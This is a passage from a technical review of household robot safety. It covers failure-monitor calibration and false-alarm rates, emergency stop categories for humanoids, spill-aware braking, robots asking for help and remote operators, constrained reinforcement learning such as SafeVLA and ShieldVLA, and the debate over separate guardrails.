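The probability is also an average over all the calibration sets that a developer might have collected. With 19 runs, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% whenever all 19 scores fall in the lower 90% of the distribution, which has a probability of $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%. About one in seven developers who follow the procedure for a 5% rate would get a monitor with more than twice that rate. Running two monitors together weakens the guarantee further, because if each has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ and either can sound the alarm, the combined rate can reach $2\alpha$.

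### What distribution shift does to the threshold

Exchangeability fails when the calibration runs come from a laboratory and the new ones from a dim kitchen. Suppose the highest score in each successful laboratory run follows a normal distribution with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2. A threshold of 1.33 then gives 5% false alarms. If the kitchen's lighting raises every score by 0.3 without affecting the robot's success, 44% of successful runs exceed the threshold. A shift that lowered the scores would cause fewer false alarms but hide more failures, which is more dangerous because nobody would notice.

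Xu and colleagues found that changed conditions can trigger too many alarms on real robots. They set alarm thresholds using familiar starting conditions, then tested the robots with a crumpled towel next to a spatula, or with a towel of a new colour. With some scores, the detector flagged every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds set using successful runs from the changed conditions worked better, but a developer can't collect such runs in advance for each customer's kitchen. They add that many of the "successful" runs were slow and jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

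A partial remedy is to include changed conditions in the calibration data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) reran policies with extra objects on the table, different backgrounds and reworded instructions, and used these runs both to train a SAFE-style detector and to set its threshold. They tested the detector with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting, and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught.

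On a real robot with π0, the extra data raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54, but an alarm that sounds in every run would have scored 0.73. Constant alarms score well on F1 when most runs fail, as they did here, but the detector is still far from useful with π0. With another VLA, π0-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the constant alarm. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shifts.

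A software update can also cause a shift, because the new policy moves differently. Liu and colleagues trained and calibrated ReAP on π0's runs, then used it on OpenVLA. Its balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 77% for a monitor trained on OpenVLA itself. A company that updates its robots' policy every month would have to recalibrate the monitor just as often.

### Why most alarms may be false

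Suppose a robot fails in one errand out of 1,000, and its monitor catches 90% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 errands, 100 fail and the monitor catches 90 of them. The other 99,900 succeed, and 5% of those, or 4,995, trigger false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\% .$$

At 50 errands a day, the household gets two or three false alarms daily and a real alarm about every three weeks, so people would soon learn to dismiss all of them.

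This problem is hard to see in published tests because their robots fail so often. In Figure's home trials, 44% of runs failed. At that rate, 93% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. A monitor that looks excellent during development can therefore become a nuisance as the policy improves, even if its error rates stay the same, because a larger share of its alarms will be false.

If a policy fails once in 1,000 runs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. Guaranteeing that rate with the ranking rule requires at least 1,109 successful calibration runs, all from conditions like the customer's. The studies above used between 10 and a few dozen successful runs for most tasks.

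Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms, but it helps less when the same odd-looking scene misleads both. If their errors were independent, two monitors that each raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs would both do so in only 0.25%. In one of ReAP's tests with OpenVLA, its two parts flagged 13 and 14 of 75 successful runs. Both flagged the same run in six cases, compared with the two or three expected if their errors were independent. Requiring agreement would also have reduced the number of failures caught from 62 to 41 out of 75.

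### When an alarm is worth acting on

A 1.8% chance of failure can still justify a response if the response causes little disruption. If responding causes a loss $c$ and prevents a loss $L$ whenever the alarm is real, it is worthwhile on average when $P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \times L > c$. At 1.8%, $L$ has to be at least 56 times $c$. Slowing down for two seconds to avoid breaking a mug probably meets this condition, but calling a remote operator several times a day to avoid an unfolded towel doesn't. TAIL-Safe's small corrections disrupt the task very little, so it can tolerate more false alarms than a monitor that ends the task.

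If one failure in 50 would hurt somebody, and the monitor catches harmful and harmless failures equally well, only about one alarm in 2,800 precedes an injury. A short pause at each alarm may still be worthwhile, since a scald is far worse than 2,800 short delays. But it would be better to lower the alarm threshold only when the robot is carrying something hot or someone is close. None of the monitors compared here does that, because their scores don't distinguish a hot mug from an empty one.

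### Warning time and stopping time

The warning also has to come early enough to allow a response before the harm occurs. Many papers report the average alarm time as a fraction of the run, which doesn't show whether the alarm came early enough. An alarm 30% of the way through a run is too late if the robot dropped the mug at 20%. The time between the alarm and the failure is a more useful measure, but it requires deciding when the failure began. Annotators for *FailureSpot* (2026) went through recordings frame by frame and marked the first clear deviation from the task, such as missing the object or getting stuck. Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model estimate when the failure began, so the alarm times in the table are approximate.

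Failed runs in that test lasted 535 steps. At 20 steps a second, ReAP's alarm came on average about 1.2 seconds before the failure began, and FIPER's came 4.7 seconds after it. In TAIL-Safe's test of picking up sweets, the warning came on average 0.41 seconds before the failure.

With the same 0.2-second delay and braking at 2 m/s² as in the earlier stopping-distance example, a robot needs 0.45 seconds to stop from 0.5 m/s and 0.7 seconds from 1 m/s. After a warning of 0.41 seconds, the slower robot would have almost stopped, but the faster one would still be moving at 0.58 m/s. If both robots first had to finish half a second of an action chunk, neither would have begun to brake by then.

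The average warning time can also look adequate when many warnings are too short. Developers would learn more from the share of failures in which the warning time is longer than the robot's stopping time, with missed failures counted as zero warning. For some accidents, even a prompt alarm is too late. In one of *SAFE*'s real-robot examples, the alarm sounded after an object had slipped out of the gripper. That is soon enough to ask someone to pick the object up, but braking the robot can't stop a dropped mug of tea from hitting the floor, which takes 0.45 seconds from one metre up.

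## Stopping safely, recovering and handing over to a person

When a monitor raises an alarm, or a safety filter finds no permitted action, the robot must give up its task and switch to a fallback behaviour, such as braking, setting down a load or calling a person. The fallback has to work wherever the robot is and whatever it is holding.

### Three ways of not delivering the tea

Suppose a robot never brings the tea to the sofa. This could happen in several ways:

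- Refusal: the robot declines the request and leaves the mug in the kitchen.
- Safe non-completion: the robot turns round, puts the mug at the back of the worktop and reports that it couldn't deliver it. The task has failed, but nobody and nothing comes to harm.
- Unsafe abort: the robot gives up in the living room and puts the mug on the floor next to the child.

A success rate counts all of these as failures. Tsai and colleagues want evaluations to distinguish between safe non-completion, unsafe failure and unnecessary refusal. They also want evaluations to keep measuring useful progress, because otherwise a robot that refused everything would look perfectly safe. If a bystander grabs the mug in time, Tsai and colleagues would record a rescue and give the robot no credit for preventing harm.

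Refusing a task works best before the robot has started. Once it is holding a mug, refusing leaves the mug in its hand, and cancelling a cooking task doesn't turn off the hob. The state the robot stops in also has to stay safe. A robot that stands still, holding a mug out of a child's reach, is safe only until its battery runs low.

### What happens when the power goes off

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which affect a humanoid very differently from an arm bolted to a table.

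| Category | Power to the motors | Bolted-down arm | Standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Brakes lock the joints | Falls |
| 1 | Kept while the robot slows down, then cut | Slows under control, then locks | Can sit or kneel before the power goes |
| 2 | Kept throughout | Holds its position | Keeps its balance |

The standard doesn't accept category 2 as an emergency stop, because a robot that still has power can move if its controller is faulty. This rules out an option that otherwise seems ideal for a humanoid. Category 0 is usually safe for the robot arm, although locked brakes can keep someone's hand pinned.

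A standing humanoid behaves like an upside-down pendulum that its motors constantly correct. If the corrections stop and the body stays stiff, a small lean $\theta_0$ grows as

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{h/g}}\right),$$

where $h$ is the height of the centre of mass. With $h = 0.85$ metres, $\sqrt{h/g}$ is 0.29 seconds, and a lean of one degree becomes ten degrees in about 0.9 seconds. For a 30 kg robot, the fall that follows releases the 250 joules calculated earlier.

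A robot in mid-stride can't come to rest just by freezing its joints with the power on. It has to place a foot about $v\sqrt{h/g}$ ahead of its centre of mass, where $v$ is its speed, $h$ is the height of its centre of mass and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. At 1 m/s, that is 29 centimetres. If the robot is walking towards a child, this last step brings it closer to the child.

Agility Robotics has moved its warehouse humanoid, Digit, towards Category 1. Digit's third generation had only a remote emergency stop for this kind of safety, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. A later version keeps its motors powered until it can stop gently without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the robot also has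 a separate safety controller built to "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

A Category 1 stop still depends on the controller that lowers the robot. If the walking controller has failed, the robot may fall before it can sit down. A safety controller can reliably cut the power, but cutting the power doesn't keep the robot upright.

### Braking with a full mug

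A robot on wheels keeps its balance without power, but hard braking can still throw tea out of the mug. Under a steady deceleration $a$, the surface of a liquid tilts by $\arctan(a/g)$. At 2 m/s², the braking rate in the earlier examples, the tilt is 11.5 degrees. If the braking starts suddenly, the liquid overshoots like a pendulum and reaches about twice that angle. In a mug 8 centimetres wide, the tea then rises 17 millimetres at the front edge, enough to spill if the mug was filled to a centimetre below the brim.

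*Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) describes an emergency stop for robots that carry liquids. The software models the liquid as a small pendulum whose length depends on the container's width and the liquid's depth. Twenty times a second, it recalculates the quickest stop that keeps the liquid's tilt relative to the container within a limit, so a plan is ready when an emergency comes. The plan can tilt the container as well as slow it.

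They tested the method on a Franka arm, a common research robot with seven joints. The arm was moving at about 0.49 m/s when the stop began, carrying a cylinder 80 millimetres wide filled with water to a depth of 100 millimetres. An ordinary stop, with the same penalty on jerky motion but no model of the liquid, took 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. With the liquid model, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees, slightly over the 5-degree limit. If the arm slowed at a steady rate, the extra 0.14 seconds would add only about 3 centimetres to the stopping distance.

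The result depends on how well the model fits the container. When Hynninen and Kyrki made the model's pendulum 50% too long, the water tilted by 8.1 degrees. With a pendulum 50% too short, it tilted by only 1.8 degrees, but the stop took 0.99 seconds. In their simulations, errors in both directions were about equally harmful, so one cautious stop on the real arm isn't a sound basis for choosing a short pendulum whenever the mug is unfamiliar.

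A home robot would also break some of the method's assumptions. The method assumes that the liquid is level with the container when the stop begins. Special motion planners can ensure this, but a VLA's movements may not. It also assumes that containers are nearly full and simple in shape, which excludes many mugs. Finally, it treats every direction of movement as equally dangerous, although moving towards a child is clearly more dangerous than moving away.

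The software also penalises a spill far more heavily than a slow stop, so when it can't avoid both, it lets the arm travel further before stopping. Tsai and colleagues would have the robot avoid the person first and then limit the spill. That order is better for hot tea because a mug that hits a child will probably spill anyway.

### Acting while a safe response still exists

A robot's ability to remain within its safety limits, which Tsai and colleagues call viability, depends partly on what it is carrying. In their thought experiment, a robot delivers an empty container and later a full one. If someone walks in front of it, its normal stop is harmless when the container is empty but splashes the person when it is full. A gentler stop could prevent both the collision and the spill, but only if the robot starts braking earlier.

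The braking formula shows how much earlier a robot carrying a full mug must start to brake. At 0.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, a robot with an empty mug can brake at 2 m/s² and stop within 16 centimetres. A robot with a full mug can slow at only about 0.43 m/s² if the tea's tilt is to stay below 5 degrees after a sudden start to the braking, so it needs 39 centimetres. If a child appears 30 centimetres away, the robot with the empty mug can stop in time, but the one with the full mug has no safe response unless it can swerve or use the Franka arm's braking method. A filter that still used the braking rate for an empty mug would wrongly classify the situation as safe.

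The robot could estimate how much tea it is carrying from the force at its wrist, since a quarter of a litre adds about 2.5 newtons. But this force doesn't indicate how hot the tea is or how close it is to the brim. The robot could avoid the problem by treating every mug as full and hot, but it would then have to slow from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s to stop within the original 16 centimetres.

A robot that reacts sooner also has more ways to respond. Tsai and colleagues point out that the delay runs from a change in the room to a change in the robot's motion, including the time spent on movements the robot has already committed to, so a high command rate isn't enough for a fast reaction. They suggest a fast layer that can react without waiting for the slower reasoning model. This layer would still need information about the tea, or its quick reaction could spill it.

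Robots can also try to predict trouble. Tsai and colleagues describe Predictive Semantic Safety, which uses a vision-language model to forecast physical events and checks whether a backup manoeuvre would still be feasible. Other researchers have trained monitors that estimate whether a humanoid can still bring its whole body to a safe stop. A prediction helps only if it leaves enough time to complete the response.

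Tsai and colleagues propose using water and a padded moving obstacle to test whether a robot acts while it can still recover safely. Researchers would first vary the load, floor grip and available space to find the point after which safe recovery is no longer possible, then check whether the robot acts before it. Tsai and colleagues haven't run the test, so it is unknown how often current household policies fail to act in time.

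### Sitting down when a person appears

A humanoid can also get into a stable position before an emergency. Agility Robotics introduced its Digit 5 humanoid in September 2026, in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). The announcement, as quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a robot that watches for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In the company's video, Digit 5 drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said that the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected", according to Pearl (2026) in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*.

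This is a sensible use of the time before contact, because the robot will already be low and stable if it later loses power. But a promotional video shows only that the robot can do this under conditions the company chose. Agility would also need to show how long the movement takes, what happens to a load of up to 50 pounds (23 kg), and whether the folding legs could catch someone standing nearby.

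Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility supplements the robot's own sensors with equipment from its partner FORT Robotics. A person can stop a robot at once with a hand-held pendant, and other systems extend detection to the space around the robot. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027.

The same behaviour would be much less useful in a home. Workers may come round a warehouse corner a few times an hour, but a family is in and out of the kitchen all evening. A robot that sat down each time would finish few chores and often block the way. Agility's co-founder Hurst, quoted by Stacker, said household humanoids were more than ten years away. 1X is far less cautious and plans to deliver its first by the end of 2026.

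### Asking before acting

Some failures start with a misunderstanding, which a question could clear up. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should ask. It uses the conformal ranking rule that also sets alarm thresholds:

1. Developers collect example requests for which they know the right next step.
2. For each one, the language model assigns a probability $f$ to every candidate step. The error score is $1 - f(\text{right step})$.
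3. The ranking rule turns these scores into a limit $\hat q$.
4. In use, the robot keeps every step with $f \ge 1 - \hat q$. If exactly one is left, it carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose $\hat q = 0.8$, so a step passes if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.2. Someone asks for "the tea" when there are two mugs on the worktop, and the model assigns 0.55 to taking the green one and 0.35 to taking the white one. Both pass, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.08, only the green mug would pass, so the robot would take it without asking.

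In experiments, KnowNo reached its users' target success rates with 10–24% less human help than methods without a guarantee. The guarantee holds on average over requests like those in the calibration data. With a target of 90% and one decision per errand, a robot doing 50 errands a day could still choose wrongly on five of them. A higher target lowers the threshold each possible step must meet, so more steps pass and the robot asks for help more often.

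*Introspective Planning* (2024) found that KnowNo asked for help far too often, even when a request was clear. Its method has the language model reason about what is ambiguous before choosing a step. This gives the right steps higher probabilities, which lowers $\hat q$, so fewer irrelevant steps pass the threshold. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), an uncertain robot first asks its teammates to choose their steps again in a different order, and asks a human operator only if that doesn't resolve the uncertainty.

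These methods find out what a person wants, which is only part of safety. KnowNo's calibration doesn't cover errors in perception or in the policy that moves the arm, so a robot can select the right mug with high confidence and still grip it badly. The guarantee also requires the person to answer faithfully. Even a faithful answer can miss a hazard, since someone on the sofa who confirms "yes, the green one" may not know that a child is standing behind the robot.

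### Remote operators

If nobody at home can help, the robot can ask someone elsewhere. 1X plans to have employees steer NEO through chores it hasn't learned. This backup is useful because people recognise many unfamiliar situations that a policy gets wrong, and their corrections provide training data from the states where the robot fails. Asking also delays the robot by only a few minutes when, for example, it has put down an unlabelled bottle and needs to know whether it contains bleach.

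A remote operator may be too slow to stop the robot when a hazard develops quickly. Suppose the video takes 0.1 seconds to reach the operator, who reacts in 0.7 seconds, and the command takes another 0.1 seconds to return. A dropped mug would land before the operator reacted. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 51 centimetres before stopping, even with hard braking, compared with 16 centimetres if its own sensors triggered the stop. If the operator is not already watching and first needs five seconds to understand the scene, the distance grows to 3 metres.

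A remote operator therefore can't be the fallback for a spill or a collision. The robot has to reach a stable state by itself and then call the operator, even when the Wi-Fi fails. Its safety filter should stay on while someone is steering, because the operator sees the room with a delay and only through the robot's cameras.

Makers of home robots have published little about how often operators step in or how many robots each operator supervises. In Figure's trials in 30 homes, 44% of trials failed, which gives only a rough upper limit on the share that involved a safety intervention. Every trial with a safety intervention counted as a failure, but trials in which the robot left a toy out did too, so the true share could be far lower.

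How many robots one person can supervise depends on how often they need help at the same time. If each robot needs two three-minute calls an hour, it needs help 10% of the time. With eight robots per operator, the chance that at least one of the other seven also needs help when a call comes in is

$$1 - 0.9^7 \approx 52\%,$$

so about half the calls would have to wait. If each robot needed only one such call every ten hours, an operator could look after 20 robots and the chance would be 9%. Both figures assume that the calls are independent. A faulty software update could make the whole fleet call at once.

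Better policies make the operator's job harder in another way. In the second case, the operator handles about two calls an hour and spends the other 54 minutes watching robots that need no help, which makes it hard to stay attentive. The easy problems disappear first, so the remaining calls are the unusual ones, and the operator has had less practice steering. Regular simulator training could help if it covers emergencies as well as routine chores.

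Remote help also lets a stranger see into the home. An owner who books an operator for the laundry can tidy up and close the bedroom door first, but in an emergency the robot may need help without warning, perhaps while a child is in the bath. Making the operator wait for permission delays help further, but without that requirement the company can look into the house at any time. Blurring people in the video would protect their privacy, but it could also hide a hand caught in the robot's gripper. If the robot can put down its load and wait safely, the household has time to decide whether to let anyone look.

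## Training safety into the policy or enforcing it from outside

Safety filters, runtime monitors and fallbacks act from outside the policy and leave it unchanged. Developers can also train the policy itself until it rarely proposes a dangerous movement. The two approaches can be used together, but researchers disagree about whether a well-trained policy could ever do without an outside check.

### The case for training it in

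A typical safety filter receives only a map of obstacles and the next few movements, without the instruction and full camera images that the policy receives. That missing context can determine whether a movement is harmful. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of a kettle, which tilts the same way whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A safeguard with too little context also blocks harmless movements. According to USC Viterbi's *New AI Lets Robots Decide Which Collisions Are Safe* (2026), a standard robot reaching into a cluttered fridge freezes to avoid knocking over an empty water bottle.

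A filter also tends to act late, when the robot is already close to a limit. A good policy could avoid an emergency by carrying the tea round the far side of the sofa before the child came near. And capable policies sometimes recover from their own errors. On this view, safety is part of competence and should improve with it.

Post-training, which is further training on examples of good responses and on people's ratings, has made chatbots much more likely to refuse harmful requests. It can help robots too. In the tests by Jindal and colleagues, 200 training examples were enough to make a robotics model much better at leaving forbidden objects alone. But choosing the right object doesn't ensure that the arm moves safely. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that checks on text do not establish whether an action respects the limits of the hardware and the surroundings.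 To make the movements safer, developers can use reinforcement learning with a measure of harm.

### Training under a cost limit

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, which counts safety violations, and a limit on it:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b .$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over a run, $J_c$ is its expected total cost, and $b$ is the limit. The usual method turns the limit into a price $\lambda$ per violation:

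$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty per violation, $\lambda$, and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises while the average number of violations is above the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose a shortcut past a vase adds 0.10 to the expected reward and causes 0.5 violations on average. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the expected penalty is only 0.05, so the policy learns the shortcut. If this takes the average number of violations over the limit, $\lambda$ rises, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ the expected penalty of 0.15 exceeds the added reward.

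In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a VLA for a mobile robot with an arm. They trained it in simulated homes with five kinds of hazard: narrow corners, obstacles that have left the camera's view, fragile objects standing close together, precariously balanced objects such as a knife on a table's edge, and dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. They set the cost limit at 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, a method that trains on task reward alone.

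The table gives the success rate and the average cost per run. The middle column shows a version of FLaRe that subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward, without a limit.

| Task | Task reward only | Penalty in the reward | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
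| Find it and pick it up | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Safety training doesn't have to make a robot worse at its tasks. Compared with FLaRe, the total penalty for unsafe behavior fell by 84%, while task success rose by about three percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the robot goals and instructions so unfamiliar that almost every run failed. In these runs, FLaRe's average cost was 71.7, largely from repeated collisions, while SafeVLA's was 2.2. The robot running SafeVLA typically explored cautiously for a while and then stopped moving around. This is the best evidence here that a policy can learn to fail safely without an outside check.

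The limit is much weaker than a filter's guarantee, though. It applies to the average across runs, so 99 clean runs and one run with 200 violations would satisfy a limit of 2.3, roughly the one used for finding objects. Each violation also counts the same, whether the robot bumps into a door or knocks a knife off a table, although the method allows a separate limit for each kind of violation. And the limit applies only to the training conditions. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting or materials, or all three at once, the average number of violations per run when finding an object rose to between 2.5 and 3.2. Every change took the average over the limit, though it stayed far below FLaRe's 12.4.

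The evidence from real robots is limited. The team demonstrated one picking task on a two-armed robot, and a separate program first converted the camera images into object positions. None of the five hazards involves a person.

### A successor that separates safety from the task

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue that penalizing violations trades safety against reward throughout training, which can leave a policy both overly cautious and occasionally unsafe. Their method trains a second network, the safety critic, to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation after a given action. This is the reachability idea from safety filters, used here during training. When the critic's estimate is well above zero, the policy learns only from the task reward. Otherwise, it learns only to choose actions that the critic scores as safer.

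A vision-language model produces the safety score that the critic needs for each camera image. It rates the image on several questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. The developers calibrate these ratings with one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The finished policy runs without the critic or the vision-language model.

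In five simulated environments, ShieldVLA raised the share of runs that succeeded without any violation by an average of 13 percentage points over SafeVLA. Summing the published costs gives a 55% reduction (the paper states 57%). On SafeVLA's own tasks, violation-free success rose from 59% to 68% for navigation and from 34% to 49% for fetching, so about half of the fetching runs still failed or included a violation.

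In one comparison, ShieldVLA, whose policy learned to avoid violations, completed far more tasks than a fixed policy corrected by a learned runtime filter. The filter had a slightly lower cost in the navigation task, 1.22 compared with 1.44, but only 24% of its runs succeeded without a violation. In each of the other four environments, ShieldVLA matched or beat the filter on cost and succeeded more often.

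ShieldVLA also held up well when colours and lighting changed. Tayal and Nambi say this is because the critic becomes more cautious in unfamiliar scenes and steers the policy towards recovery sooner. That can't be the whole explanation, because the critic doesn't steer the policy after training.

### Where the failures come from

Constrained training can learn directly from failures because the safety cost marks what went wrong, whereas imitation learning would copy them. But the failures have to be varied. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method in simple one-room scenes without the five hazards, the average safety cost when finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0, and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. The resulting policy was slightly less safe than one trained in the full set of scenes with a simple penalty for violations. Much of SafeVLA's improvement therefore comes from the situations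 it trained on rather than the cost limit.

A robot that learns by trial and error makes mistakes as it learns. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves those mistakes into a video world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after each action, and uses the predicted safety costs in training. This avoids real damage, but the model can mispredict the spills and slips that matter. Tayal and Nambi store unsafe moments and train the critic on them repeatedly, and they acknowledge that very rare unsafe events remain hard to learn from. Developers can stage some of these events, so the remaining gap consists mostly of accidents they did not anticipate.

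### The argument for separate guardrails

That gap is the starting point for Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper. A foundation model is a large network with broad training, such as a VLA or a language model. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Homes and similar places present an unlimited variety of tasks and hazards, and people's expectations change, so developers can't specify or test everything in advance.
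2. Catastrophic failures are rare, so training data contain few of them.
3. Even a well-trained model will therefore sometimes propose something dangerous. If all the safety is inside the model, nothing stops the robot from doing it.
4. No single outside mechanism is enough. A collision filter can't recognise that handing over a knife is dangerous in a certain context, and a language model is too slow to prevent a collision.
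5. Engineers can test, audit and update a safeguard separately only if it is independent of the model it checks.

They conclude that robots need guardrails that are separate from the model, divided into specialised parts and impossible to bypass. A decision gate checks each plan and can reject it or ask the user a question. An action gate checks each motor command and changes it if necessary.

In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering how context affects a robot's safety. A chatbot can treat a request for bomb instructions as dangerous whoever makes it, but a robot has to judge whether what is in the room makes an ordinary request dangerous. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), they recommend explicit written rules for the model, safety checks at several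 stages of the system, and training data that include information about safety. So they, too, would train some of the safety in, but they reject relying on any one layer.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is sound, but it counts against guardrails too, because engineers who can't list every hazard for the policy can't list them for the guardrail either. A guardrail has an advantage mainly where a short rule, such as a speed limit near people, covers many situations.

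Ordinary recordings contain few failures. SafeVLA shows that developers can produce many failures on purpose, but they can do this only for hazards they foresee, so failures from other hazards remain scarce in the data.

Experiments strongly support the third premise for today's policies. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA still commit safety violations in simulation, and nothing stops those violations. But the premise doesn't establish that guardrails will always be necessary, because a guardrail can cause harm too. Suppose a future policy would hurt someone in one errand out of 10,000, and a guardrail prevents 90% of those injuries. The guardrail also intervenes wrongly in one errand out of 100, and one in 50 of these interventions causes an injury, for example by freezing the robot with a hot pan in its hand. The guardrail would then cause two injuries per 10,000 errands while preventing 0.9. A guardrail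 has to become more accurate as the policy improves, or it will eventually do more harm than good.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with a case of this kind. A robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing there with the pan. In their design, the gates cooperate. The system responds to the burn risk by widening the keep-out zone around the child from a radius of 0.3 metres to 1 metre, and the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere further away. This is a sensible design, but they haven't built or tested it. In a narrow kitchen, there may be no route that stays a metre from the child, and the robot would again be stuck holding the pan.

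Adding specialised modules also increases unnecessary refusals. If three modules each independently block 5% of harmless actions, together they block about 14%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that the decision gate approve a plan whenever the action gate can keep it safe. The modules then depend on each other, so engineers have to test them together as well as separately. Feng and colleagues likewise warn that analysing a robot component by component misses failures that spread from one component to the next.

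The fifth premise is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the policy and the guardrail each overlook a child in 1% of encounters. If their errors are independent, both overlook the child in one encounter out of 10,000. If glare in a shared camera makes the guardrail miss half of the children that the policy misses, both overlook the child in one encounter out of 200. Separate sensors help with glare, but they help less when both systems contain foundation models trained on much the same web data, a problem that Kim and colleagues concede.

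Delay is also a problem, because a large model such as the one in CORE can take seconds to judge an image. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate restrict the robot's movements until the decision gate has finished, but this is safe only if moving more slowly or at a greater distance is safe.

The case for an outside check is strongest for speed, force and distance, where a simple mechanism can enforce the limit. The most serious objection is that a guardrail able to judge semantic hazards, such as those involving hot tea, allergies and toddlers, has to understand nearly as much as the policy, which would make it another large network without a proof of safety. This is partly right, but the guardrail doesn't need to know how to fold a towel, and it can be cruder than the policy, for instance by treating every mug as hot. For semantic hazards, an outside check is useful only to the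 extent that its errors differ from the policy's.

### When a correction confuses the policy

An outside check can also make the policy less reliable. Suppose a filter pushes the tea robot's arm left, away from a child. If no demonstrator held a mug there, the filter has caused a distribution shift, and the policy's next movements may be poor.

Safety filters don't always reduce task completion overall, and in SafeLIBERO the AEGIS filter raised it. In other tests filters reduced it severely, and two groups have tried opposite remedies.

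The filter that Römer and colleagues built only brakes the arm along its planned path. They also withhold speed measurements from the policy, so that its input is the same whether the arm is moving slowly or quickly.

They tested the filter on three simulated tasks with a moving ball on the table, 100 runs each. The policy succeeded in 69% or 72% of runs with the filter, depending on whether the rules allowed gentle contact, and in 70% with the filter switched off. With a CBF filter, it succeeded in 4%. Using the filter did lower success indirectly, because it needs the policy's movements as joint angles. The original controller, which didn't need this conversion, succeeded in 91% of runs.

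On a real arm, they ran three tasks close to people, 30 runs each, and tried one of them with a second policy:

| Task | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | 77% | 80% |
| Taking a block from a hand | 100% | 97% |
| The same, with a small VLA | 77% | 80% |
| Putting a fork into a mouth | 63% | 63% |

No run with the filter broke a safety limit. Without it, every run did, and the robot was in violation 56% of the time on average. Violations included moving too fast within a person's possible reach, so most may not have involved contact. In the sorting task, a control barrier function (CBF) filter reduced success to 43%, because the arm often reached positions from which the policy couldn't recover. The measured feeding runs used a printed face, and the team tried the task on a real person only as a demonstration.

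Braking on the path works well if the person soon moves away, but if someone left a chair in the way, the robot stops in front of it and stays there. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work.

### Training the policy for detours

Huang and colleagues let the safety filter push the arm off its path and train the policy to cope with this. Their method, InteR-VLA, adds demonstrations in which people complete the same task along different paths. In one version, they curve or shift the path with no obstacle present. In the other, an obstacle blocks the direct path and they move the arm over it or around either side. Neither version requires running the filter during data collection.

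The mathematical argument is short. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of situations in ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the one in the varied demonstrations and $p_S$ the one that the robot meets with its filter on. If a fraction $\beta$ of the data is varied, the distance $D$ between the training data and the situations in use satisfies

$$D(p_{\text{mix}}, p_S) \le (1-\beta)\,D(p_0, p_S) + \beta\,D(p_\nu, p_S).$$

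Mixing in the varied demonstrations therefore reduces the gap if they are closer to the filtered robot's situations than the ordinary ones are. The inequality doesn't establish whether a given set of demonstrations is closer or whether the policy will succeed, so both have to be tested by experiment.

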